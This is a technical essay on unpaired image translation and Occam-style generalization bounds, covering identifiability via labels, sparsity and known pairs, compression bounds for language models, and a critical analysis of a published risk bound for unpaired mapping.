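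Dividing the points into two groups can be enough to rule out the mirror image. On the line segment, suppose a point at position $x$ is red with probability $x$ and blue otherwise. The red points then have density $2x$ and the blue points $2(1-x)$. Together they are still uniform, so the mirror image matches the overall distribution. But it gives the red points the distribution that the blue ones should have, and a discriminator given only the red points can detect the error. A label that recorded only whether a point was near the middle would not help, because the mirror image would match both groups.

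The condition always fails when the groups don't overlap, as with boots and sandals, because we can find two regions of boots that are equally likely among boots and contain no sandals. Such labels stop the network from turning boots into sandals, but it can still swap one boot for another. Shrestha and Fu also showed that small violations of the condition do limited harm, though a violation that lets the network rearrange all the boots freely might not be small.

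### One known pair

In May 2026, Shrestha and colleagues proved that a single correct pair can replace labels for every example, which can be expensive to obtain. Their method measures simplicity by how many input coordinates affect each output coordinate, rather than by depth. It minimises the number of non-zero entries in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. The mapping must also be invertible, match the target distribution and reproduce the known pair.

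The main assumption is that the intended mapping is itself sparse. For each input coordinate, some set of output coordinates must have only that input in common. The theorem also requires the derivatives to vary enough across examples and the known pair to be random. The sparsity assumption is plausible for rotating an image and for local changes like sharpening, because each output pixel depends on only a few input pixels. It is less plausible when many parts of the image have to change together.

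The proof has three steps. First, an earlier theorem about sparse mappings shows that any solution can differ from the intended mapping only by reordering the input coordinates and transforming each one separately. Second, matching the distribution leaves very few such transformations, because a smooth function that preserves the distribution of a single number is either the identity or a reflection about the median, which is the choice between $x$ and $1-x$ again. With $D$ coordinates, this leaves at most $D!\times 2^D$ candidates, or eight for $D=2$. Third, a random pair eliminates all the wrong candidates with probability one, because a reflection leaves only the median in place and a wrong reordering agrees with the true pair with probability zero.

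Without sparsity, the pair would not be enough to pick out one mapping. In a Gaussian domain with three or more dimensions, infinitely many rotations leave any given point unchanged, so infinitely many mappings would agree with the pair and still match the distribution. Most of these rotations mix many coordinates, so counting non-zero derivatives penalizes them heavily, while counting layers does not penalize them at all.

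The experiments agree with this. Shrestha and colleagues translated handwritten digits into digits turned by 90 degrees and measured the root-mean-square error per pixel:

| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Matching the distribution | 0.50 |
| With the sparsity penalty | 0.63 |
| With one known pair | 0.65 |
| With both | 0.20 |

Neither addition helped without the other. On the same task, CycleGAN had an error of 0.60, and Shrestha and Fu's 2024 method, which was given the label of every digit, had an error of 0.35. When Shrestha and colleagues repeated the experiment with five different pairs and shorter training, the error averaged 0.37, so part of the advantage over the method with labels depends on long training.

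These results are also a problem for the simplicity hypothesis. The translation network was shallow and exactly as wide as the theory requires, with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, one for each pixel of a 32-by-32 image. Yet it had an error of 0.50 when trained without pairs or a sparsity penalty. Turning an image by 90 degrees only reorders its pixels, so the intended mapping has depth zero, and the network still had one more hidden layer than the minimum. But in a test on lung cancer cells, a known pair also improved the matches for a single linear layer, with no hidden layers, that translated readings of gene activity into readings of DNA accessibility. The pair again helped only in combination with the sparsity penalty.

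On more complicated images, one pair wasn't enough. For edges and rotated shoes, the method's images had an LPIPS distance from the true photographs of 0.40 with one pair, 0.38 with five and 0.32 with ten. StarGAN-v2, which used no pairs, scored 0.39, and the 2024 method scored 0.29 using labels for the type of shoe. The researchers attribute the gap to real images being only approximately sparse and to imperfect training.

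### How flow and diffusion models choose

Many newer methods for unpaired translation use flows or diffusion processes instead of adversarial training. Flow matching starts by drawing an example $x$ from $D_A$ and an unrelated example $b$ from $D_B$. It then trains a network $v$ to predict the direction from one to the other at a random point on the straight line between them:

$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_t\big((1-t)x+tb\big)-(b-x)\big\|^2 .$$

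Many such lines pass near any given point, so the network learns their average direction. To translate a new example, we start at that example and follow $v$ from $t=0$ to $t=1$.

For a given pair of distributions, only one $v$ minimises this loss, so a perfectly trained network gives the same alignment whatever its depth. On the line segment, two points that follow the same $v$ can't pass each other, so they keep their order and the answer is always $x$ rather than $1-x$. Flow matching removes the ambiguity by a fixed rule that, like a limit on depth, uses no information about the intended mapping.

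Other methods use rules closer to least movement. FM-OT, a variant of flow matching, uses optimal transport to choose which examples to connect. Schrödinger bridges, a related family of diffusion methods, are designed to find the random process that connects the two distributions while departing as little as possible from pure noise. This is equivalent to optimal transport with some randomness added. In sample images from Shrestha and Fu, CycleGAN, ordinary flow matching and FM-OT all turned portraits into cartoons of unrelated people.

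Their 2025 method, diversified flow matching, adds the group labels to this framework. Training one flow on all the groups doesn't work. If the straight lines for two groups cross halfway, the network can give only one direction there, and examples from each group end up in the other group's target. Shrestha and Fu therefore let each group follow its own learned, curved paths. Adding up the groups' losses still failed in some runs, because training could lower the total by changing the paths without moving the examples to the right place. They instead fit a separate flow to each group's paths and require all these flows to match a shared one. In practice, they learn the paths first and then train the shared flow. This shortcut relies on the groups not overlapping, but if they don't overlap at all, the diversity condition fails and the labels no longer guarantee a unique mapping.

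## What do classical Occam bounds guarantee?

Benaim and colleagues named their main assumption after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Theorems in learning theory seem to support this advice, at least for supervised learning. An Occam bound limits how much worse a function can do on new examples than it did in training, and the limit is tighter for functions with shorter descriptions. Theorems like this make the simplicity hypothesis sound more plausible.

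### From one function to many

Suppose a learner receives $m$ labelled examples, drawn independently from the same distribution, and the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. For instance, the loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training error $R_S(h)$ of a function $h$ is its average loss on the training set, and its test error $R(h)$ is its expected loss on a new example.

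If we choose $h$ before looking at the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

$$\Pr\big[R(h) > R_S(h)+\epsilon\big]\le e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

With 100,000 examples, there is at most a 5% chance that the test error exceeds the training error by more than 0.004.

A real learner looks at the data first. It searches through many functions and keeps one that did well, and the more functions it tries, the likelier it is that one of them did well by luck. To allow for this, we divide the failure probability we are willing to accept, $\delta$, among all the functions in advance. Each function gets a share $w(h)$, and the shares add up to at most 1. Setting $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}=w(h)\,\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives each function its own margin:

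$$\epsilon(h)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/w(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. So the probability that any function exceeds its margin is at most $\sum_h w(h)\,\delta\le\delta$.

A code is a convenient way to set the shares. Give every function a string of bits, and make sure that no string is the beginning of another. Now toss a fair coin until the results spell out one of the strings. A string of $|h|$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-|h|}$, and only one string can come up, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. We can therefore use $w(h)=2^{-|h|}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function $h$ then satisfies

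$$R(h)\le R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) derives a slightly looser version in the same way. One of its example codes represents each function as a compressed file containing a computer program.

For a function with a 1,000-bit code, 100,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{693.1+3.0}{200{,}000}}\approx 0.059 .$$

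If the function makes mistakes on 2% of the training examples, we can be 95% confident that it makes mistakes on less than 8% of new ones, a gap of about 0.06. A 10,000-bit code raises the gap to 0.19. A network with a million weights, stored at 32 bits each, has a gap of about 10.5. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because the error rate can't exceed 1.

### The 1987 version

The idea goes back to *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987), which studied how to learn a rule $f$ from correctly labelled examples. Suppose the shortest description of $f$ has $\ell$ bits. According to *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025), an "Occam algorithm" must always find a rule that fits all $m$ examples and has at most $\ell^c m^\alpha$ bits, where $c\ge 1$ and $0\le\alpha<1$.

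A rule with an error above $\epsilon$ fits all the examples by luck with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$. There are roughly $2^{\ell^c m^\alpha}$ rules within the length limit, so the chance that any bad one fits is at most about

$$2^{\ell^c m^\alpha}(1-\epsilon)^m .$$

As $m$ grows, the second factor shrinks faster than the first grows, because $\alpha$ is less than 1. Requiring $\alpha < 1$ also rules out memorising, since a list of $m$ yes-or-no labels takes about $m$ bits and the algorithm has to find something shorter.

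Blumer and colleagues concluded that learning is possible if a fast method can find a nearly shortest rule that fits the data. In their textbook on computational learning theory, Kearns and Vazirani (1994) presented this result as a formal justification of Occam's principle, "albeit in a restricted setting".

### Classes too large for a code

A code made of finite strings can describe only countably many functions, so it can't cover all the functions that a network with real-valued weights can compute, which are uncountable. Several other bounds handle this case.

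One of them uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. If it equals $d$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between training and test error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

for every function in the class. So $d$ takes over the role of the code length. A classifier on the real line that uses the sign of a polynomial of degree $n$ comes from a class of VC dimension $n+1$. The number of parameters isn't always such a good guide, though. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: The Core Argument*, discusses the standard counterexample, the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$. They have one parameter and infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can separate any number of suitably placed points in any way.

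Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution of the data, so it can give tighter results. Attach a random sign $s_i=\pm1$ to each example and see how well the losses of some function in the class can line up with the signs:

$$\mathfrak{R}_m=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i\,\mathrm{loss}(h,x_i)\Big],\qquad R(h)\le R_S(h)+2\,\mathfrak{R}_m+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

A network large enough to fit any labels can make mistakes on exactly the examples whose sign is positive. Then $\mathfrak{R}_m=\tfrac12$, the middle term is 1, and the bound is vacuous.

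Structural risk minimisation handles a sequence of classes $H_1,H_2,\dots$ of increasing VC dimension. As with the code, each class gets a share $w(n)$ of the failure probability. The learner then picks the function with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H_n)+\ln(1/w(n))+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} .$$

A learner that does not know the right class in advance needs more data, but in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's analysis the extra amount grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

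Neural networks could naturally be divided by depth here, with $H_n$ containing the networks of $n$ layers. The penalty shrinks as the sample grows, so with enough data the learner will accept a deeper network for even a slight improvement in fit. But the simplicity hypothesis requires the limit on depth to hold no matter how much unpaired data there is.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the code with a probability distribution $P$ over functions, called the prior, which we choose before seeing the data. The learner returns a second distribution $Q$, the posterior, and makes each prediction with a function drawn from it. One common version is

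$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}R(h)\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}} ,$$

where the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one function and $P(h)=2^{-|h|}$, the divergence is $|h|\ln 2$, and we have the Occam bound again apart from a small extra term. The learner can choose $Q$ in any way it likes. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, only the prior and the training performance enter the bound.

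### Bounds for language models

For networks with billions of weights, VC and Rademacher bounds are usually vacuous, and so are many standard PAC-Bayes bounds. Researchers have made more progress by compressing trained networks and using the compressed size as the code length.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first meaningful guarantee for language models, including some with more than 800 million parameters. Larger models compressed better and had better bounds. However, these bounds treated each document as one example. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, as Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues point out, so the models had to be compressed by a factor of more than 100, after which they wrote ungrammatical text.

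*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) instead counts each token, a word or word fragment that the model predicts, as a data point. This gives far more data points, and the paper obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened these bounds for models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. If we round each parameter to $b$ bits, the code length per training token is about

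$$\mathcal{C}=\frac{b\ln 2}{20} .$$

For three bits this is roughly 0.1. The gap between training and test loss is then at most

$$\mathcal{C}\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}+\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}}+\text{the loss added by rounding},$$

where $V$ is the number of possible tokens and $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The $\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}}$ is the cost of mixing in a little random guessing, which keeps the worst possible loss finite.

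Finzi and colleagues give typical values for these terms. With 50,000 possible tokens, they add up to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, and random guessing would have a loss of about 11. So the bound guarantees a test loss below about 3.8 nats, which is much better than guessing but nearly twice the training loss.

They also evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models that starts at 70 million parameters, using four bits per parameter. The bound improved as the models got larger. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because rounding damaged it too much.

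*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a much shorter code, which stores instructions for retraining a model instead of its parameters. A "student" model generates candidate training texts, and a stronger "teacher" model selects which ones the student learns from. The code records only these selections, which take few bits when the two models make similar predictions. Anyone with the student's starting point, the random seed and the list of selections can rebuild the student exactly.

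This takes about one bit per parameter for models with the best ratio of data to size. The resulting bounds beat those from four-bit rounding, even if we assume that rounding does no damage. As a rough estimate, using one bit per parameter in Finzi and colleagues' formula lowers the two largest terms from about 1.7 nats to about 0.6. Qiu and colleagues also found that, among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes. The number of parameters or layers can therefore be a poor guide to how much information a trained network contains.

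Guarantees like these for very large networks seemed out of reach a decade ago. However, they apply only to the compressed model, so they cover the student and not the teacher. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) has the same limitation. An AI research agent has to describe its solution in a short message, and the bound applies to the model that a second agent rebuilds from the message. Finzi and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the next token in contexts from the training data. They acknowledge that it may matter more whether the model writes good text, which their bound doesn't address.

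A short code also does not always give a guarantee about the whole population. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proposes a measure of description length based on the course of training. This measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error on two standard image datasets, but its accompanying theorem covers only a fixed, finite test set.

### Any function can have a short code

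Suppose two functions have the same training error, and one has a 1,000-bit code and the other a 100,000-bit code. The first has a much better guarantee, but that doesn't by itself mean it is more likely to be right.

But we could have swapped the two strings before seeing the data, and then the second function would have had the better guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David make the same point and conclude that no hypothesis inherently generalises better than another. The derivation requires us to choose the code before we see the training data, because the shares $w(h)$ must not depend on the sample. Otherwise, we could give a one-bit code to a function that had memorised the training set.

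This freedom can be useful. For a fine-tuned language model, for example, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* encodes only the change from the original model. The original may have billions of parameters, but they add nothing to the code length because they existed before the new data.

We can't give every function a short code. At most 1,024 functions can have codes of ten bits or fewer. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, Shalizi (2010) argues that the proofs rely only on this scarcity and not on the functions being simple. He numbers all possible classification rules and keeps only those whose number is $p^{p^p}$ for some prime $p$ up to the sample size. With 100,000 examples, that leaves fewer than 10,000 rules, most of them with enormous numbers. If one of them fits every example, it is almost certainly very accurate, because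 the chance that any rule with an error of 0.1% or more fits them all is below $10^{-39}$.

The example has a flaw, because "run rule number $p^{p^p}$" is itself a short program, which makes these rules simple by Kolmogorov's standard. We can fix this by picking 10,000 programs at random from all those that are a million bits long. Almost none of them will have a shorter description. If we pick them before seeing the data, the bound on the gap for 100,000 examples is only about 0.008, much tighter than the 0.059 for functions with 1,000-bit codes. However, none of the 10,000 programs is likely to fit the data at all.

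Pedro Domingos made this criticism in 1999. He accepted ease of use as a reason to prefer simple hypotheses, but objected to the claim that, of two hypotheses with the same training error, the simpler one probably has the lower test error. The theorems show only that if we choose a small set of hypotheses in advance and "by good fortune" one fits the training data, it will probably also fit new data. As Sterkenburg recounts, Domingos added that the theorems don't help us choose the set. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that for every problem where the simpler hypothesis does better, there is another where it does worse.

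### Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" theorem

Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, formalized the objection as a theorem. The 1987 proof by Blumer and colleagues requires a limit on the number of hypotheses the learner considers, and Herrmann applied the same limit to the most complex hypotheses instead of the simplest. The resulting learner needs no more data than the original. Herrmann argues that if the 1987 theorem justifies Occam's razor, the new theorem justifies preferring complex hypotheses.

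Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the "most complex" hypotheses may not exist, since descriptions can be arbitrarily long. Shalizi finds this objection unfair. In his view, Herrmann's algorithms are well defined once we fix a way of representing the hypotheses, and the original Occam algorithms depend on the representation too.

Herrmann says that Occam algorithms need a hidden assumption to ensure that the small set contains a good hypothesis. Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that the length limit, $\ell^c m^\alpha$, is always at least $\ell$, so the true rule is always within it. This is correct, but the amount of data needed for a good guarantee grows with $\ell$. If the true rule is very long in the chosen code, the theorem guarantees little for a sample of realistic size. A useful guarantee therefore still depends on the true rule being reasonably short in a code that we chose without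 knowing the rule.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They defend the method on practical grounds. Complexity has a natural minimum, so a learner that knows nothing about the true rule can start with the simplest hypotheses and allow increasingly complex ones until one fits.

This is very close to Galanti and colleagues' procedure of adding layers until the discrepancy is low enough, but a good fit to labels is a much better reason to stop than a low discrepancy. With enough labelled examples, a hypothesis from a small set that fits the labels is probably close to the true rule. When the discrepancy is low, the intended mapping might still need another two layers.

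### Sterkenburg's defence

Sterkenburg accepts most of these criticisms but still thinks learning theory supports a version of Occam's razor. His version applies to classes of functions, where simplicity means a low VC dimension, which, unlike code length, doesn't depend on how we describe the functions. Training error is a reliable guide to test error for every function in a class, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. Anyone who wants that reliability therefore has a reason to keep the class simple.

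This is an argument about means and ends, and it doesn't require the world to be simple. But a simpler class is less likely to contain a good function. Sterkenburg says that the guarantee is relative to the class, meaning that the learner will probably find nearly the best function in it, but even the best may be poor. We have to use what we already know about the problem to choose a class that contains a good function.

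A sequel, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization* (2026), extends the argument to classes too rich for this guarantee, such as all polynomials. For these classes, minimising training error alone gives no comparable guarantee, but a learner can get a weaker one by dividing the class into simpler parts and accepting a somewhat worse fit in exchange for simplicity.

One objection is that this helps only if the division suits the problem. The philosopher John Norton, for instance, thinks that talk of simplicity merely stands in for specific facts about the subject. Sterkenburg replies that even when the truth is complex, the method will approach the best possible error with enough data, however we divide the class, provided that the parts together can approximate any function. Preferring simplicity can therefore be a good strategy even if the world isn't simple. This seems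 right, although convergence may be extremely slow if the division is bad.

The defence doesn't apply to the simplicity hypothesis, which is the kind of claim about the world that Sterkenburg avoids. No theorem about the gap between training and test error can establish that the intended mapping is among the simplest that fit the training data.

Sterkenburg's argument also relies on a safeguard that unpaired learning lacks. In supervised learning, if we pick a simple class that contains no good function, the training error will probably be high, and we can try another class. In unpaired translation, a class with nothing close to the intended mapping can still contain a mapping with low discrepancy, so we may not notice that we chose a bad class.

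### Equal guarantees for right and wrong alignments

An Occam bound depends only on the training error, the code length, the sample size and $\delta$, so two functions with the same training error and code length get the same guarantee, however much they differ. This is fairly harmless in supervised learning, because both functions have to agree with the labels on most examples.

If we choose a finite class of discriminators in advance and give each one a code as well, the same steps limit how far the discrepancy on new data can exceed the discrepancy on the training sets. A short code for the mapping then helps keep its outputs looking like real drawings on new data.

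On the line segment, the mappings $x$ and $1-x$ fit equally well at the same depth, and a reasonable code would give them about the same length. Both therefore get the same guarantee of low discrepancy on new data, and both meet it. But if $x$ is the intended mapping, its risk is 0, while the risk of $1-x$ is $1/3$.

Choosing a code in which $x$ is much shorter than $1-x$ would tighten the guarantee for $x$, but it would still be a guarantee about discrepancy. To guarantee alignment, a bound has to limit the risk $R[h,y]$. The bound that Galanti and colleagues proved for unpaired mapping is meant to limit this risk, but the learner can't measure it on unpaired examples, old or new.

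## What does the risk bound for unpaired mapping prove?

Benaim and colleagues bound the risk of a learned mapping by comparing it with other learned mappings, because comparing it with the intended mapping would require pairs. If all the networks that fit produce nearly the same drawing for each photograph, and at least one of them is close to the intended mapping, then they are all close to it.

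### From agreement to accuracy

Write $\mathcal F$ for the low-discrepancy set, i.e. all mappings in the hypothesis class that fit well enough:

$$\mathcal F=\{h\in H:\ \mathrm{disc}(h\circ D_A,D_B)\le\epsilon\}.$$

Suppose the loss obeys the triangle inequality, as the sum of absolute pixel differences does. Let $h_1$ be the learned mapping and $h^*$ the member of $\mathcal F$ closest to $y$. Going from $h_1$ to $y$ by way of $h^*$ can't be shorter than going directly, so

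$$R[h_1,y]\le R[h_1,h^*]+R[h^*,y]\le\sup_{h_2\in\mathcal F}R[h_1,h_2]+\inf_{h\in\mathcal F}R[h,y].$$

The supremum is the disagreement term. A learner can look for it without pairs by training a second network that fits the data and differs from $h_1$ as much as possible. The infimum is the distance from the intended mapping to the closest mapping in $\mathcal F$, which nobody can estimate without pairs.

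For squared error, the inequality needs a constant factor. Galanti and colleagues use 3, but 2 is enough because $\|a+b\|^2\le2\|a\|^2+2\|b\|^2$. Taking the square root of every risk removes the need for this factor.

The proof uses no properties of networks or images. The lemma holds for any set $\mathcal F$ and any function $y$, including a $y$ that doesn't produce drawings. It is therefore relevant to learning only if there is some reason to expect both terms to be small.

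For the distance to the nearest neighbour, that reason is the Occam's razor property. Take a family of hypothesis classes, such as networks with at most one layer, at most two, and so on. The intended mapping has the property at level $(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2)$ if every class that contains a mapping with discrepancy at most $\epsilon_1$ also contains one whose risk is at most $\epsilon_2$ as well. When the classes are nested, we only need to check the smallest class that fits, because the larger ones contain all of its mappings. The lemma then becomes

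$$R[h_1,y]\le\sup_{h_2\in\mathcal F}R[h_1,h_2]+\epsilon_2 .$$

Several very different mappings can have the property at once. Benaim and colleagues thought this was the case for photographs of building façades and their label diagrams. The lemma doesn't go wrong there, but it stops being useful. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ both have the property, $\mathcal F$ contains a close neighbour of each, and going from $y_1$ to $y_2$ through these neighbours and $h_1$ gives

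$$R[y_1,y_2]\le2\epsilon_2+2\sup_{h_2\in\mathcal F}R[h_1,h_2].$$

The disagreement term is therefore at least half the distance between the two targets, minus $\epsilon_2$. So if the property holds and the disagreement is small, there is essentially one answer. But this conclusion depends heavily on the property, which is an assumption about the world that unpaired data can't test.

### A repair that failed

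In 2018, Galanti and the same two colleagues called this argument "not rigorous" because it assumes, without explaining why, that a low discrepancy comes with a nearby intended mapping. They wanted a bound that replaced the distance to $y$ with a discrepancy, which a learner can estimate.

Galanti and colleagues first considered only mappings $h$ for which $h\circ y^{-1}-\mathrm{Id}$ never stretches distances. Loosely, the error of $h$ must change slowly from one drawing to the next. Their theorem bounds the risk of $h_1$, up to a constant factor, by the disagreement term plus the lowest discrepancy among the members of $\mathcal F$ that meet this condition. Because the condition contains $y^{-1}$, we would need to know the intended mapping to tell which members of $\mathcal F$ to include, although Galanti and colleagues wrote that both terms could be estimated directly.

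The theorem is also false in more than one dimension. Suppose points are spread uniformly over a disc of radius 1 and the intended mapping leaves every point where it is, but the learner always returns a rotation $h$ by 60 degrees. The rotation moves a point at distance $r$ from the centre by exactly $r$, since the centre, the old position and the new one form an equilateral triangle. The error $h(x)-x$ therefore preserves distances and meets the condition. The disagreement is zero because the learner always returns the same mapping, and the discrepancy is zero because the rotation fits perfectly. The theorem then implies that the risk is zero, but it is $\mathbb E\,r^2=\tfrac12$, the same as always guessing the centre.

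### The 2021 theorem

The version published in 2021 drops the condition and adds a term for what the condition had assumed. It also covers finite samples and training procedures in general. For given settings (such as depth, learning rate and batch size), $\mathcal F$ is now the set of all mappings that the procedure might return from the training data, depending on the random initial weights and the order of the examples. These mappings must all fit about equally well, each with a discrepancy at most $c$ times the lowest in $\mathcal F$, for some constant $c\ge1$.

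Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be samples of $m_1$ and $m_2$ examples. Suppose that both domains lie in bounded convex regions, and that the discriminators in $C$ are bounded and twice continuously differentiable. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all settings and every $h_1\in\mathcal F$ at once,

$$\begin{aligned}R[h_1,y]\ \lesssim\ &\sup_{h_2\in\mathcal F}R_{S_A}[h_1,h_2]\;+\;c\inf_{h\in\mathcal F}\mathrm{disc}(h\circ S_A,S_B)\;+\;\inf_{h\in\mathcal F}\ \inf_{d\in C,\ \beta(d)\le1}K(h,d;y)\\&+\widehat{\mathfrak R}_{S_A}(\ell_H)+\widehat{\mathfrak R}_{S_A}(C\circ H)+\widehat{\mathfrak R}_{S_B}(C)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\min(m_1,m_2)}}\,,\end{aligned}$$

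where

$$K(h,d;y)=\mathbb E_{x\sim D_A}\big\|\nabla d(y(x))-(h(x)-y(x))\big\| .$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times", where the constant depends on $L$, the largest distance between two points of the target region. With unlimited data, the bound in the proof multiplies the disagreement by 3, the discrepancy by 6 and $K$ by $6L$. For 64-by-64 colour images with values between 0 and 1, $L$ is about 111.

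The disagreement term is the one from the lemma, averaged over the training photographs. The discrepancy term measures how well the procedure's best mapping fits.

The approximation term $K$ is the new part. The vector $h(x)-y(x)$ points from the correct drawing of $x$ to the one that $h$ produces, and the gradient $\nabla d$ points in the direction in which the score of the discriminator $d$ rises fastest. $K$ is small if some discriminator's gradient at each correct drawing nearly equals this error vector. The theorem includes only discriminators with $\beta(d) \le 1$, where $\beta(d)$ is the greatest curvature of $d$.

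The second line of the bound accounts for the error from working with samples. Its three Rademacher complexities cover the losses between two networks, discriminators applied to network outputs, and discriminators alone. For typical networks they shrink roughly like $\sqrt{\ln m/m}$. Galanti and colleagues set them aside, and we will too.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof shows that a mapping with a large risk must have either a large discrepancy or a large $K$. Fix a photograph $x$ and write $v=h(x)-y(x)$ for the error. Taylor's theorem gives

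$$d(h(x))-d(y(x))=\nabla d(y(x))^{\top}v+\tfrac12\,v^{\top}H_d(u)\,v ,$$

where $H_d$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $u$ lies between the two drawings. If the slope of $d$ at $y(x)$ were exactly $v$, the first part would be $\|v\|^2$, the squared error itself. Any mismatch costs at most $L$ times its length, and the curvature costs at most $\tfrac12\beta(d)\|v\|^2$. Averaged over photographs, the left side is the gap that $d$ exposes between outputs and real drawings, which can't exceed the discrepancy. So

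$$\mathrm{disc}(h\circ D_A,D_B)\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac{\beta(d)}2\Big)R[h,y]-L\,K(h,d;y),$$

and with $\beta(d)\le1$,

$$R[h,y]\le2\,\mathrm{disc}(h\circ D_A,D_B)+2L\,K(h,d;y).$$

This limits the distance from $y$ to any member of $\mathcal F$. We choose the member with the smallest $K$. It may not fit best, but its discrepancy is within a factor $c$ of the best, which is why $c$ appears in the theorem. Substituting the result into the lemma for squared error gives the bound, apart from the sampling terms.

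A discriminator alone can detect the whole error in the following example. Let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let the intended mapping be $y(x)=x$, and suppose the learner always returns the constant $\tfrac12$. The error vector at $b$ is $\tfrac12-b$, which is the slope of $d(b)=\tfrac12(b-b^2)$. This discriminator has curvature 1, so $K=0$. The gap it detects is $\tfrac18-\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac1{24}$, and twice that is $\tfrac1{12}$, which equals the risk.

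Now suppose that the learner returns $1-x$. The error at $b$ is $1-2b$, which is the slope of $b-b^2$. But that function gives $b$ and $1-b$ the same score, so it can't distinguish them. Its curvature of 2 is also over the limit, so the best allowed slope is again $\tfrac12-b$, which leaves $K=\mathbb E\,|\tfrac12-b|=\tfrac14$.

| What the learner may return | Disagreement | Discrepancy | $K$ | Risk if $y(x)=x$ |
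|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12$ only | 0 | at least 1/24 | 0 | 1/12 |
| $1-x$ only | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| $x$ or $1-x$ | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1/3 |

When the learner might return either $x$ or $1-x$, the disagreement is $\mathbb E\,(2x-1)^2=\tfrac13$. More data doesn't reduce it. The sample average converges to 1/3, and is typically within about 0.03 of it with 100 examples and about 0.003 with 10,000. With the published factor of 3, the bound is 1, which is larger than the risk of even the worst mapping from the interval to itself, 7/12. The square-root version of the lemma gives 1/3, the smallest bound that can hold for both outcomes.

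The learner that returns only $1-x$ is more worrying. Every quantity it can measure is zero, just as for the learner that returns only $x$. The two differ only in $K$, and calculating $K$ requires $y$.

### Several acceptable answers

So far we have assumed one intended mapping, but some tasks have several acceptable ones. For example, an edge drawing of a shoe can correctly become a photograph of a red shoe or a blue one. Let $T$ be the set of acceptable mappings. The learner only has to be close to one of them, and we can take the minimum over $y\in T$ on both sides of the theorem's inequality.

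The result is true but may be useless, because the disagreement can be large even when training succeeds, as when one run colours the shoes red and another colours them blue. Galanti and colleagues therefore split the network into an encoder (the early layers) and a decoder (the rest). They fix the encoder's weights and let $\mathcal F$ contain only the well-fitting networks that share them. They hope that the encoder determines the colours, so that all the decoders that fit must agree. Because the theorem holds for every setting at once, and the encoder's weights count as settings, they can search for the encoder that minimises the disagreement and discrepancy.

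Fixing the encoder reduces disagreement whether or not the encoder is good. Suppose the decoder can only compute increasing functions of a number between 0 and 1. Whether the encoder passes on $x$ or $1-x$, the only decoder that fits perfectly returns its input unchanged. Both encoders bring the disagreement and the discrepancy to zero, so the search criterion doesn't favor either. If the answers $x$ and $1-x$ are both in $T$, either is acceptable. If only one is, we again have to rely on $K$, now with the smallest value over $T$.

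If the decoder instead has enough freedom to swap colours or flip its output, the disagreement remains even though the encoder is fixed. The network has to be split into encoder and decoder at the right layer, which the theorem doesn't identify.

### Does disagreement grow with depth?

Galanti and colleagues use the bound to recommend the smallest network depth that reaches a low discrepancy. They argue that as a network gets deeper, the discrepancy falls but the disagreement rises.

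In the 2018 version, part of this is a theorem. There the threshold $\epsilon_0$ is fixed, and

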